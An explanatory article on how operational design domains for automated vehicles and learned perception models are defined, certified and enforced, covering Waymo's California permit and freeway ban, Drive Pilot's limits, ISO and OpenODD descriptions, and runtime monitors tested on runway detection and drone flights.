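# Keeping an AI system's certified operating domain valid as the world, its users and the model change

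## What it means to approve a system for an operating domain

Regulators and manufacturers approve some AI systems only for stated conditions. Driverless taxis are the clearest example. In California, Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars under a permit that specifies where, when and in what weather the cars may drive. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out the terms that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025. Within a mapped area, the cars may use any road a taxi needs, from freeways to driveways, at any legal speed and at any hour. The terms allow driverless trips in any rain or fog, but not when snow or ice is widespread on the road.

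Other companies have much tighter terms. An early permit, which The Robot Report described in 2021, let five Cruise cars carry passengers in parts of San Francisco between 10 pm and 6 am, at no more than 30 mph. Terms still vary, as the list that California DMV (2026) updated on 5 November shows. The table compares some of them with Waymo's.

| Company | Permit | Place | Hours | Speed | Weather |
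|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Public use | Parts of Northern and Southern California | All | Any speed limit | No widespread snow or ice |
| Nuro | Public use | San Mateo and Santa Clara Counties | All | 25–35 mph | Light rain, light to moderate fog |
| Mercedes-Benz | Public use | Freeways and highways in four regions, plus two interstate routes | Daytime | 40 mph | No floods, snowstorms, or heavy smoke, dust or fog |
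| WeRide | Driverless testing | San Jose and Santa Clara | Daytime | 50 mph | Clear, cloudy or light rain |
| AutoMo | Driverless testing | Part of Sunnyvale | 9 am–9 pm | 45 mph | Clear, light rain or fog |

Waymo's row was out of date within a week, because on 11 November 2026 the DMV barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reported that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 and that another had apparently tried to get round a Highway Patrol traffic break. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that similar incursions in May had already led Waymo to pause freeway trips, change its software and start again in late July. The permit covered freeways, and Waymo's statement of its terms contains no exception for roadworks.

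### The domain a system is designed for and the domain it meets

Engineers call the conditions in such a permit the operational design domain (ODD), or operating domain for short. The usual definition comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats it and defines the ODD as the conditions in which a driving system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

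Under the SAE definition, a car can fail inside its ODD, because a design can fall short. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) cites the international standard ISO 34503, which instead defines the ODD as where the system "can perform the dynamic driving task safely". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, watching the road and reacting. Taken literally, the ISO wording puts whatever the car cannot handle outside the domain, so no car could fail within it. The SAE wording suits a permit better, because a regulator can hold a manufacturer to a description written in advance, but hardly to a boundary that only accidents reveal.

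Two related terms are easy to confuse with the ODD. The target operational domain, which BSI (2023) also takes from ISO 34503, is the range of real conditions a system may encounter where its operator plans to deploy it, including conditions it was not designed for. The operational domain is the range of conditions the system actually encounters in use. Suppose a company plans a taxi service in a mountain town with a car whose ODD excludes snow-covered roads. Those roads are part of the target operational domain as soon as the company chooses the town. The operational domain stays within the ODD through a dry July but extends beyond it when snow first covers the roads. The company can engineer and test the car for snow, which widens the ODD, or keep the fleet parked on snowy days.

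The terminology is not settled. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary for automated transport, lists "target operational domain" and "current operational domain" as synonyms of ODD. Anyone who follows it has no separate terms to distinguish the conditions engineers designed for from the conditions a vehicle meets on the road.

### Who must act when the domain ends

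SAE also publishes a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The relevant part here is who has to act when a system reaches the edge of its domain.

At Level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person is still driving and must watch the road throughout, including for the edge of the operating domain. At Level 3, the system drives while it is switched on. The person may attend to something else but must take over when the system issues a request, known as a transition demand. A Level 4 system does not depend on anyone taking over and must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 5 system has no domain limits. California's rules apply the term automated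 driving system (ADS) only to Levels 3 to 5.

Waymo's taxis are Level 4, and Drive Pilot, the Mercedes-Benz motorway system, is Level 3. The level does not measure the size of the operating domain. Betz and colleagues point out that two Level 4 cars may differ in whether they can drive at night.

### Who certifies

Much of the world uses type approval, in which a public authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, and its decision covers every car built to that type. Betz and colleagues report that Germany's motor transport authority approved Drive Pilot this way in December 2021, under a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping.

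In the US, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal regulator does not approve a model before sale, but acts afterwards if it finds a defect.

A state or city may then add a permit for one place. In California, the DMV decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers to ride in them. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), a decision by the Commission's staff, records how Waymo's permitted area grew to include San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in 2022, parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and further parts of the state in November 2025. San Diego's transit agency objected to the latest expansion, partly because stalled cars might block its trolley tracks, and wanted local governments to have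 input. The staff replied that the DMV is responsible for road safety and that the question of local control belongs in a separate rulemaking.

California's permit for deploying autonomous vehicles relies a good deal on self-certification. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to name the operational design domain and certify that the vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also certify that it has completed at least 50,000 miles of road tests throughout that domain (two sets of 500,000 miles for heavy trucks), that the vehicles comply with federal standards unless exempt, and that it is "satisfied" that they are safe. The DMV reviews the submission and may demand more data or bring in outside experts.

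"Certified" can mean that a manufacturer has signed a statement, that an official has found the documents convincing, or that a laboratory has tested a sample. Betz and colleagues write of Drive Pilot's "approval" in Germany and its "certification" in parts of the United States, which are quite different procedures. Computer scientists use "certificate" to mean a mathematical proof about what a model will output. The strength of the evidence differs enormously among these uses.

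### The form of a certificate

In spite of those differences, all these certificates come down to a claim of one form: version V, in domain D, fails no more often than R. In symbols,

P(V fails | conditions drawn from D) ≤ R.

V is the whole system, hardware and software. California DMV identifies Waymo's approved cars by make and model year, for example the Jaguar I-Pace of 2021 and 2024, but two cars of the same make and model year can run different software and so behave differently. Within the software, the trained model needs the most care. Engineers collect recordings of roads, label what is in them, and run a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs on those examples come close to the right ones, instead of writing rules for recognising things like traffic cones. They hold back other examples as test data. Its score on the test data estimates how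 well the model will do on new input, provided that the new input resembles the test data. Engineers may later fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, perhaps recordings of roadworks at night. Fine-tuning can also change how the model behaves on an ordinary street at noon, because the model uses the same internal numbers in both settings.

A permit describes the operating domain D in words such as "light rain", but the model's competence depends on which examples it was trained on. Nobody can tell by inspecting the model's parameters whether that competence extends to "light rain".

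R is seldom stated as a number. California, for example, requires that the system not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Even if R were a number, test miles alone could not show that a system met a very demanding one. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting that chance at 5% gives r ≈ 3/n. A manufacturer that drove its 50,000 miles without a failure could therefore be 95% confident that failures occur less often than about once in 17,000 miles. That result provides some evidence about minor errors but almost none about deaths, which are far rarer.

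The rest of the support has to come from a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a top claim, such as "this version poses no unreasonable risk in this domain", and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on a test, an analysis or a record. California DMV wants evidence under five headings:

- functional safety, which concerns harm from faults such as a dead sensor
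- safety of the intended function, which concerns harm when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough
- artificial intelligence safety
- cybersecurity
- operational safety, meaning how the company runs the fleet

The manufacturer may also explain how its tests address dangerous situations it has not yet thought of, but the rules do not require this. A safety case can support a stronger claim than mileage can, but it can also fail in more ways, because each piece of evidence was gathered on a particular version of the system, in particular conditions, with particular people in or around the car.

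### Four ways a certificate lapses

A certificate lapses when its claim no longer describes the system in use, whether or not anyone has revoked the paper.

The system may leave its operating domain, D, for example when snow settles or a road floods. The original claim may still be true, but it doesn't apply to a car outside D. Safety then depends on whether the car detects the change and what it does next, so California requires manufacturers to describe in their applications how the car will react.

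Conditions inside D may change while its boundaries stay the same. For example, a car might fail once per million miles in dry weather and ten times per million in rain, both within its domain (the figures are invented). If 5% of its miles are in rain, it fails 1.45 times per million miles overall. In a wet season with 30% rain, the rate rises to 3.7, about two and a half times as high, with the same software on the same permitted roads. The Californian terms set the limits of each domain but don't specify how often each condition occurs, so a car can comply fully with its permit while R worsens. New things also appear inside the boundaries, such as a rebuilt junction, a new traffic law, or a kind of scooter that did not exist when the engineers collected their data.

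The users may change. A Level 3 certificate assumes a driver who understands what a transition demand is and responds to it. The dealer may have explained this to the first owner, but a second-hand buyer may have had no explanation. California requires manufacturers to plan for teaching that buyer too. Passengers also matter in driverless cars, because a ten-year-old alone in a stopped taxi is in a different position from an adult, even when the road, weather and software are identical. In May 2026 the Public Utilities Commission's staff asked Waymo for more information on how it keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars.

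A manufacturer may replace V by sending out an update or fine-tuning a model. The old test results then describe a system that is no longer in use. Most updates are probably improvements, but an update can introduce a regression, a fault in behaviour that was previously right. Whether a new approval is legally required depends on the country and the product.

A certificate can also have been wrong from the start, which can look the same from outside as one that has become invalid. Roadworks are not new on Californian freeways. Waymo's cars drove into them in May, received new software, and drove into them again in November. The safety claim may never have held for roadworks, or a change in the software or in how crews close lanes may have invalidated it. The public record does not show which. The distinction matters because going back to an earlier version can restore a claim that has lapsed,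 but not one that was never true. The DMV's order protects road crews in either case because it removes the freeways from operating domain D.

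## How an operating domain is described and what the description misses

The DMV could remove freeways from Waymo's domain with one order because it is clear which roads are freeways. Weather, traffic and road conditions are harder to define, and two companies may describe the same conditions differently. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), known as ISO 34503, gives companies a common scheme for describing them, mainly for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It does not cover how to test a vehicle against the description or how the vehicle should monitor conditions while driving.

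### From a list of conditions to a rule

The scheme sorts conditions into three groups. Scenery means whatever stays in one place, such as lanes, junctions, bridges and the temporary structures at roadworks. A lifting bridge counts as scenery even while it opens, because its location doesn't change. Environmental conditions include weather, temperature, light, particles in the air and the vehicle's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself.

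Each group branches into attributes, and each attribute has values. To describe a domain, a manufacturer works through the branches and states which values the system can handle. Under ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the standard, anyone who names a broad attribute also accepts everything listed beneath it, so a short description risks claiming too much. A manufacturer that writes "rainfall" has claimed heavy rain too. If its car can handle only light rain, it must write that limit, which the draft's example puts at 2.5 mm an hour. Statements can also be conditional. In another example from the draft, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

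ISO's format is for people to read. In April 2025, ASAM, an association of carmakers and their suppliers that writes standards for exchanging engineering data, released OpenODD 1.0 so that software can read descriptions of operating domains too (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can write a domain in structured text, a spreadsheet or a language for scripting simulated traffic, and convert between these forms.

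An earlier concept paper from ASAM compares a description to a database query that sorts every possible situation as inside or outside the domain. Terms such as "heavy rain" therefore have to be defined by measurements, which in the paper's example are more than 5 mm an hour with droplets over 1 mm across. With a file like this, an engineer can check whether a recorded drive stayed inside the domain, or compare two versions of a domain and list the test scenarios that a change has added. But the software will consistently apply whatever thresholds the file contains, even badly chosen ones.

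Whoever writes a description must also choose a default for whatever it leaves out. A permissive default allows anything not explicitly excluded, while a restrictive default forbids anything not explicitly included. ASAM warns in its paper that a permissive description with no minimum lane width may admit lanes 1.5 m wide, narrower than an ordinary car.

### A real domain: Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot had a narrow operating domain. The table arranges its early conditions under ISO's headings. They come from California DMV's permit (2023), from the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland, and from Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), whose text dates from 2019, before the system went on sale.

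| Group | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Divided motorway on the company's map, at least two lanes each way, detectable lane markings | Tunnels, toll booths, traffic lights, construction zones |
| Environment | Daylight (in California), more than 4 °C | Heavy rain, heavy fog, snowstorms, flooded roads |
| Dynamic elements | Moderate to heavy traffic, a vehicle ahead, the car in the right-hand lane, up to 40 mph (in California) | Light traffic, higher speeds |

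The car checked the fixed conditions by location. It worked out its position in two independent ways, from corrected satellite signals and by comparing signs, poles and guardrails with the map. It depended on its sensors for temporary conditions. If lane markings became hard to detect, it could rely on the map for a short time before it asked the driver to take over. It also did this when its cameras and microphones detected an approaching emergency vehicle.

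The domain later grew. *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles*, a set of slides by Shakeri (2024), gives the early German speed limit as 60 km/h. In December 2024, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024), Germany's motor transport authority approved 95 km/h after a software update that existing owners could also get, without new parts. In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz USA told dealers to update 114 cars with software that made the system available in certain construction zones (*DRIVE PILOT Software Update*, 2025). California's 2023 permit had excluded construction zones. The notice does not show a breach, since a regulator can amend a permit and the system also worked in Nevada. But drivers who had learned that Drive Pilot never worked in construction zones now had to learn that it worked in some.

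Mercedes-Benz has since stopped offering the system in new cars, as Dnistran reported in January 2026 in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. According to WardsAuto, the revised S-Class has a Level 2 system instead, and the company is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. According to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, too few customers wanted a system that worked only up to 95 km/h, had many restrictions and might hand back control within seconds. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that BMW dropped its own Level 3 option for similar reasons.

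The replacement is much less restricted. Ashby (2026) reported in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* that a hands-free system for motorways would reach Germany at the end of 2026, with a top speed of 130 km/h. Mercedes-Benz can offer the higher speed without a Level 3 approval because the driver must stay ready to handle anything the system cannot. California's permit list still included Drive Pilot in November 2026.

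### The domain as a set

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, argues that the usual definitions rest on vague terms such as "operating conditions", and replaces them with sets. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the attributes, and D(Aᵢ) the set of values that attribute Aᵢ can take. The operational domain (OD) is then the set of all combinations:

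OD = D(A₁) × D(A₂) × … × D(Aₙ)

Shakeri uses "operational domain" (OD) to mean all the conditions the surroundings could present, which is a broader set than one vehicle actually meets. The operational design domain (ODD) is the subset of the OD in which engineers designed a particular system to operate safely. An ODD specification is a finite list of statements that defines this subset.

Suppose there are three types of road (motorway, regional and rural) and a pedestrian is either present or absent, which makes six combinations. A domain defined by the statements "the road is a motorway" and "no pedestrian is present" includes only one of them. Each statement is true or false at a particular time and place, so a car can leave its domain without moving, for example when someone steps onto the road.

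Translating words into formulas can change their meaning, as Shakeri's own example shows. The English version limits the system to motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", but the formula requires that no pedestrian be present. If a stranded driver walks along the motorway, the car is inside its domain under the English version, because pedestrians are still prohibited there, but outside it under the formula.

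Shakeri also objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy", which standards bodies use for lists such as the one in ISO 34503. That list describes the surroundings and is the same for every vehicle, so Shakeri would call it a taxonomy of the operational domain. An ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever engineers change that system's sensors or design. If a manufacturer fits a cheaper camera, for example, the car's ODD may shrink although nothing on the list has changed. The distinction also matters for testing, because manufacturers need to test how a car behaves outside its ODD. In 2024 Shakeri knew of no method for generating test scenarios from the attributes of the wider domain.

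### Conditions that defeat the description

The set of combinations contains only attributes that somebody thought of. If a loose cable hangs across a lane and no attribute covers cables, every statement in the specification still holds, so the car is still inside its domain. A restrictive default doesn't help, because it applies only to attributes on the list. ASAM's concept paper accepts this limit and measures completeness against a chosen list, since nobody can specify everything that may happen on an open road. Shakeri's slides criticise another definition of the operational domain, as the sum of the conditions that vehicles encounter, with the question "What about unknowns?", but the same question applies to Shakeri's own formula.

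Waymo and the DMV could have written a limit for roadworks, though, because ISO's draft has a heading for temporary structures.

A listed condition may still have no clear boundary. California's permit for Drive Pilot excluded "heavy rain" without giving a rate, and flooded roads without giving a depth. A numerical threshold would help, but it can fail to exclude dangerous conditions. Under ASAM's example, which only illustrates the syntax, a downpour of fine drops would not count as heavy, no matter how much it reduced the camera's visibility.

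Mercedes-Benz relied partly on Drive Pilot's monitoring of its own sensors. The system asked the driver to take over if conditions interfered with them too much, and the permit likewise excluded weather that affected the system's performance. Sensor performance tracks the danger more closely than rainfall does, but nobody can tell from the description alone whether a given shower is inside the domain. If the car's estimate of its sensor performance is too high, a regulator has no independent limit to enforce. A manufacturer could use both tests, with a measured rate of rainfall as the outer limit.

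Two conditions can be safe separately but dangerous together. A car may cope with a low sun or a wet road, but fail to detect the lane markings when the sun reflects off the water. If every statement in a specification concerns a single attribute, the domain includes every combination of permitted values, even dangerous ones like this. A conditional statement, like the lower speed limit in rain, can exclude such a combination. Drive Pilot's temperature limit was a cruder solution. The danger was presumably ice, which needs both cold and water, but the limit also excluded cold, dry days.

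Ice is also hard for a car to detect. ISO's draft says manufacturers must define attributes so that the system can be aware of them. A car that cannot recognise black ice cannot follow a rule against it, so engineers have to measure something related. Drive Pilot used the air temperature and, according to Mercedes-Benz, a sensor in the wheel arch that detected water on the road. These substitutes are imperfect because on a clear night a road can freeze while the air is still a few degrees above zero, which is a reason to set the limit at 4 °C instead of 0 °C. Where nothing related can be measured, as perhaps with a thin film of oil, excluding the hazard itself would not protect anyone, because the car would not detect it and would keep driving. The manufacturer can instead exclude the roads where the danger is likely or argue in its safety case that the risk is small.

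### Why nobody can test every combination

A conditional statement can remove a dangerous combination only after somebody has found it. Ten attributes with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute each, a single car would need about 18.6 years of non-stop driving to try them all.

A simulator that runs 1,000 tests at once could test every combination once in under a week, but one successful run per combination is weak evidence because other details, such as the positions of nearby cars, vary from run to run. By the same calculation that gave 3/n for test miles, it takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a car fails less than once in 1,000 runs. Doing that for every combination would take the simulator almost 56 years. An eleventh attribute would multiply the time by five, and a software update could require starting again.

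Testers can reduce the work by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,125. Each run covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen runs are enough. Those runs would include a low sun on a wet road, but they might miss a failure that occurs only when the lane markings are also faded.

### From outside conditions to the model's input

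The descriptions so far concern a vehicle's surroundings, but a learned model receives only the numbers that sensors produce from them. When aviation engineers specify a learned component, they therefore also translate the conditions for the whole system into properties of the model's input.

A camera system that finds the runway during a landing might have a system-level domain of daylight, clear air and a distance of up to 6 km. At 6 km, a runway 45 m wide fills about 0.43 degrees of the view. If the camera spreads 60 degrees across 4,000 pixels, the runway is about 29 pixels wide in the image. Engineers can therefore restate "up to 6 km" as "at least 29 pixels wide", and they can turn daylight and clear air into ranges of brightness and contrast in a similar way. They can then check whether the training and test images cover those ranges.

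This extra step reveals changes that a system-level description hides. Halving the camera's resolution leaves the permitted distance at 6 km but shrinks the runway to about 14 pixels wide in the image. The step can also catch conditions that nobody listed. A list of weather conditions would leave out dirt on the lens, but dirt lowers the image's contrast, which a program can measure. A large painted cross that marks a runway as closed might pass these checks, because the image can still have the right size, brightness and contrast.

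A more basic objection is that engineers use learned models mainly where they cannot write down the conditions that matter. They train a pedestrian detector, for example, because they cannot define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like well enough to write an ordinary program that finds one. Specifying the images on which the detector works may be just as difficult.

A domain description can exclude images that are too dark or blurred for the detector to be reliable without defining a pedestrian, because engineers can measure darkness and blur. But those limits would not exclude a sharp, well-lit image of someone carrying a ladder, and the detector may fail on it for reasons no engineer foresaw. Engineers therefore also use monitors that compare each new input with the training data, which doesn't require anyone to list such cases in advance.

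## Monitors that detect inputs outside the domain

A runtime monitor is a component that watches a system in operation and raises an alarm or blocks an output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They tested one of each on a model that finds the runway in a camera image during landing.

- An ODD monitor checks whether the stated conditions of the operating domain hold, for instance whether the aircraft is within 3 nautical miles of the runway.
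- An OOD monitor compares each input with the training data and rejects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning those unlike the training data.
- A model-scope monitor looks for signs that this particular model is failing. The model scope is the set of inputs on which one particular model is correct.

An aircraft five miles from the runway should trip the operational design domain (ODD) monitor even if its camera image is perfect. Dirt on the lens may trip the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor even if the aircraft is where it should be. If the model puts the runway in the wrong place on a clean, ordinary image, only the model-scope monitor has much chance of catching the error. All three monitors judge one input at a time, so detecting a slow change across many inputs takes other tests.

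### Rules on position and attitude

The operating domain in the runway study requires clear daylight, a marked and fully visible runway, and an aircraft inside a cone-shaped approach path. To be inside the cone, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Its roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees in either direction, and its nose must be level or at most 8 degrees down.

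Before the model processes an image, the ODD monitor takes the aircraft's position from a satellite receiver and its orientation from motion sensors. It rejects the image if any of these six values is outside its limits. Engineers can inspect and verify rules like these as they would ordinary software. But this monitor has no information about weather, so it accepts a foggy image taken inside the cone.

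Dario and colleagues also applied the six limits to their training images, a public set of 12,212 synthetic views made with Google Earth for this task. They found that 7,868 (64%) lay inside the cone and removed the other 4,344 before training. Had they kept those images, an OOD monitor would have treated similar approaches outside the domain as in-distribution.

### Limits on how an image looks

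The OOD monitor in the study follows a method that Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, developed at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. It reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Brightness** is the average pixel value after conversion to grey, divided by the maximum of 255.
- **Saturation** is the average strength of the colours. Haze lowers it.
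- **Entropy** measures how varied the grey levels are. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i, the entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), which the monitor divides by its maximum of 8. A uniformly grey image scores 0.
- **Edges** is the share of pixels where a filter detects a sharp change from the neighbouring pixels. Blur lowers it.

Engineers calculate the four numbers for every training image and fit a curve, called a beta distribution, to the values of each. They then cut off the extremes of each curve, for example the outermost 1%, where the model had few or no training examples. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if any of its four numbers falls in those extremes.

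These limits treat each property separately, so they can miss an unusual combination. If all the bright training images contain many edges, a bright image with few edges is unusual even though each value is ordinary on its own. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the training average and accounts for how the properties vary together. Neither method identifies what is in the image, and a lorry parked on the runway would barely change the four measured properties.

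### Boxes around the model's internal features

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, called features. Images that the network treats alike tend to have similar features. *Outside the Box* (2019) uses this to build a monitor in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the finished model and record the features at one layer.
2. Separate them by class (such as "runway") and group similar ones into clusters.
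3. For each cluster, record the smallest and largest value of every feature. These limits form a box.
4. In operation, let the model classify the new input, then reject the result if its features lie outside every box for that class.

An example from *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) shows why the clusters matter. A network with two features classifies four inputs correctly, at (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). It wrongly assigns two others to the same class, at (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around all four correct points would also contain both errors, but using one box for the first two correct points and another for the last two leaves the errors outside.

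The runway study used the layer just before the model's output and built the boxes only from correct detections. It took the idea of excluding incorrect ones from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022). *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* observed that models make some mistakes even on their own training data, and that these mistakes stretch the boxes. One of the paper's models misclassified 127 of 50,000 training images. Leaving such mistakes out raised the average share of errors that the monitor caught from 75% to 77% and hardly changed how many of its alarms were justified.

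### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three metrics for comparing monitors. Dario and colleagues simplified them for single images. Let f(x) be the model's output for image x, y the right answer, and m(x) the monitor's decision, with 1 for reject and 0 for accept. For n test images:

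- Safety gain: SG = (number of images with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 1) / n
- Residual hazard: RH = (number of images with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 0) / n
- Availability cost: AC = (number of images with f(x) = y and m(x) = 1) / n

Safety gain is the share of images on which the monitor caught an error, and residual hazard is the share on which it missed one. The two add up to the model's error rate without a monitor. Availability cost is the share of images that the model handled correctly but the monitor rejected, and it is needed because a monitor that rejected every image would have the highest possible safety gain and no residual hazard.

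Counting images in this way treats every error as equally serious, although misplacing the runway matters more just before touchdown than 3 miles out. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a more realistic test, in which engineers run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. They can then count the dangerous situations the monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

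### The runway results

Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways, used 1,458 images of five others during development, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new ones. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway, reported one where there was none, or located it too imprecisely. The area shared by the detected and true outlines had to be at least 70% of the area the two covered together, so some detections counted as errors were roughly in the right place.

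The table gives the results per 1,000 test images. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often the model was wrong on the images that the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
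| Model scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 74 | 127 | 275 | 19.5% |
| ODD + model scope | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| OOD + model scope | 71 | 131 | 202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 97 of the 202 errors, but they rejected 408 images to do so. Rejecting 408 images at random would have caught about 82 errors. The model was wrong on more than one in six of the images the monitors accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

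They also argue that the monitors complement each other, because a combination catches nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. This is weak evidence, since monitors that rejected images at random would also catch more errors in combination.

The ODD monitor did little better than chance at picking out the images this model got wrong. It rejected 205 images per 1,000 for lying outside the cone, and the model was wrong on 22% of those, compared with 20% of the images inside. The OOD monitor was no better, with errors in 21% of the images it rejected. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly selective, with errors in 38% of the images it rejected.

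The OOD monitor's 191 rejections per 1,000 also seem high for ordinary test images. If engineers cut off 1% at each end of four accurate curves, the monitor should reject at most 80 per 1,000 images that resemble the training set. One possible reason for the excess is that 22 runways don't represent the appearance of 79 others very well.

### Results on corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the same test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. They left the recorded position and attitude unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage. The table shows results for the mildest and most severe levels, again per 1,000 images.

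| Damage | Level | Errors without a monitor | OOD: errors caught | OOD: correct results rejected | Model scope: errors caught | Model scope: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mild | 281 | 238 | 572 | 66 | 85 |
| Brightness | Severe | 605 | 605 | 395 | 204 | 98 |
| Defocus blur | Mild | 246 | 73 | 267 | 55 | 82 |
| Defocus blur | Severe | 616 | 616 | 384 | 130 | 154 |
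| Fog | Mild | 242 | 89 | 311 | 50 | 76 |
| Fog | Severe | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 90 |
| Frosted blur | Mild | 272 | 52 | 144 | 49 | 92 |
| Frosted blur | Severe | 407 | 284 | 433 | 83 | 104 |
| Noise | Mild | 319 | 319 | 679 | 39 | 114 |
| Noise | Severe | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |

The OOD monitor rejected every image with severe brightness, defocus blur or noise, which has the same effect as switching the camera off. That is sensible when noise makes the model wrong on four out of five images. It is harder to defend for mild noise, where the monitor rejected 679 of the 681 images that the model handled correctly. With frosted blur, the monitor rejected too few images. At the middle level, the model made 386 errors per 1,000 images, and the monitor caught only 60 of them. It rejected 194 images in all, about as many as when the images were undamaged.

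The model was still right on 707 of 1,000 images in severe fog, and the OOD monitor rejected 666 of those. The metrics count these rejections against the monitor, but the operating domain excludes fog, so the system should not have been using those images at all. The OOD monitor was enforcing a weather condition that the ODD monitor could not check.

Under severe noise, the model-scope monitor caught only 47 of 816 errors. Only 36% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 82% of all the images. This is probably because the monitor examines the features of each detection, so it may have nothing to examine if noise prevents the model from detecting any runway. Dario and colleagues recommend running the OOD monitor first and leaving the finer decisions to the model-scope monitor.

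### Flight tests at DLR

The ODD limits made a much bigger difference in DLR's flight tests. Torens and colleagues were developing a camera system to check that a landing pad is clear of people before an air taxi lands. In October 2022 they flew a six-rotor drone over an airfield at Cochstedt in Germany, with mannequins in place of people. The person detector's domain covered altitudes of 20 to 50 m, speeds of up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. Geofences (virtual boundaries) kept the drone over the plain surfaces of the airfield.

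The team made twelve flights and deliberately broke the limits on several, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They collected 6,993 images and labelled 587 chosen at random. Across all flights, 74% of the detections were right and the detector found 51% of the mannequins. When the team counted only images inside the domain, these figures rose to 96% and 87%.

The drone results may differ from those of the runway study partly because the drones flew so far outside their limits. A person seen from 80 m covers only about 39% as many pixels as from 50 m, while an aircraft slightly outside its landing cone may still have a good view of the runway. Torens and colleagues also did not report how many correct results the monitor would have discarded.

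Even inside the domain, the detector missed about one mannequin in eight. An ODD monitor would accept all the images in which the detector missed a mannequin, and the air taxi might land on someone.

On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge score stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 on the comparison flights, so a limit between those values would have separated the two groups. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of blur on one flight, and an edge score did not catch the frosted blur in the runway study.

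The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in guidance quoted by Torens and colleagues, asks designers for systems that can monitor whether inputs stay within the specified limits "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". DLR's monitor displayed its warnings to an operator on the ground and was not yet connected to the autopilot.

### Why unfamiliar inputs and errors are different sets

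Guérin and colleagues argue against judging monitors by how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, as researchers have often done, because a model can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one. The model scope is the set of inputs x for which the model's output f(x) equals the right answer Ω(x), so it depends on the model, while the definition of a familiar input doesn't.

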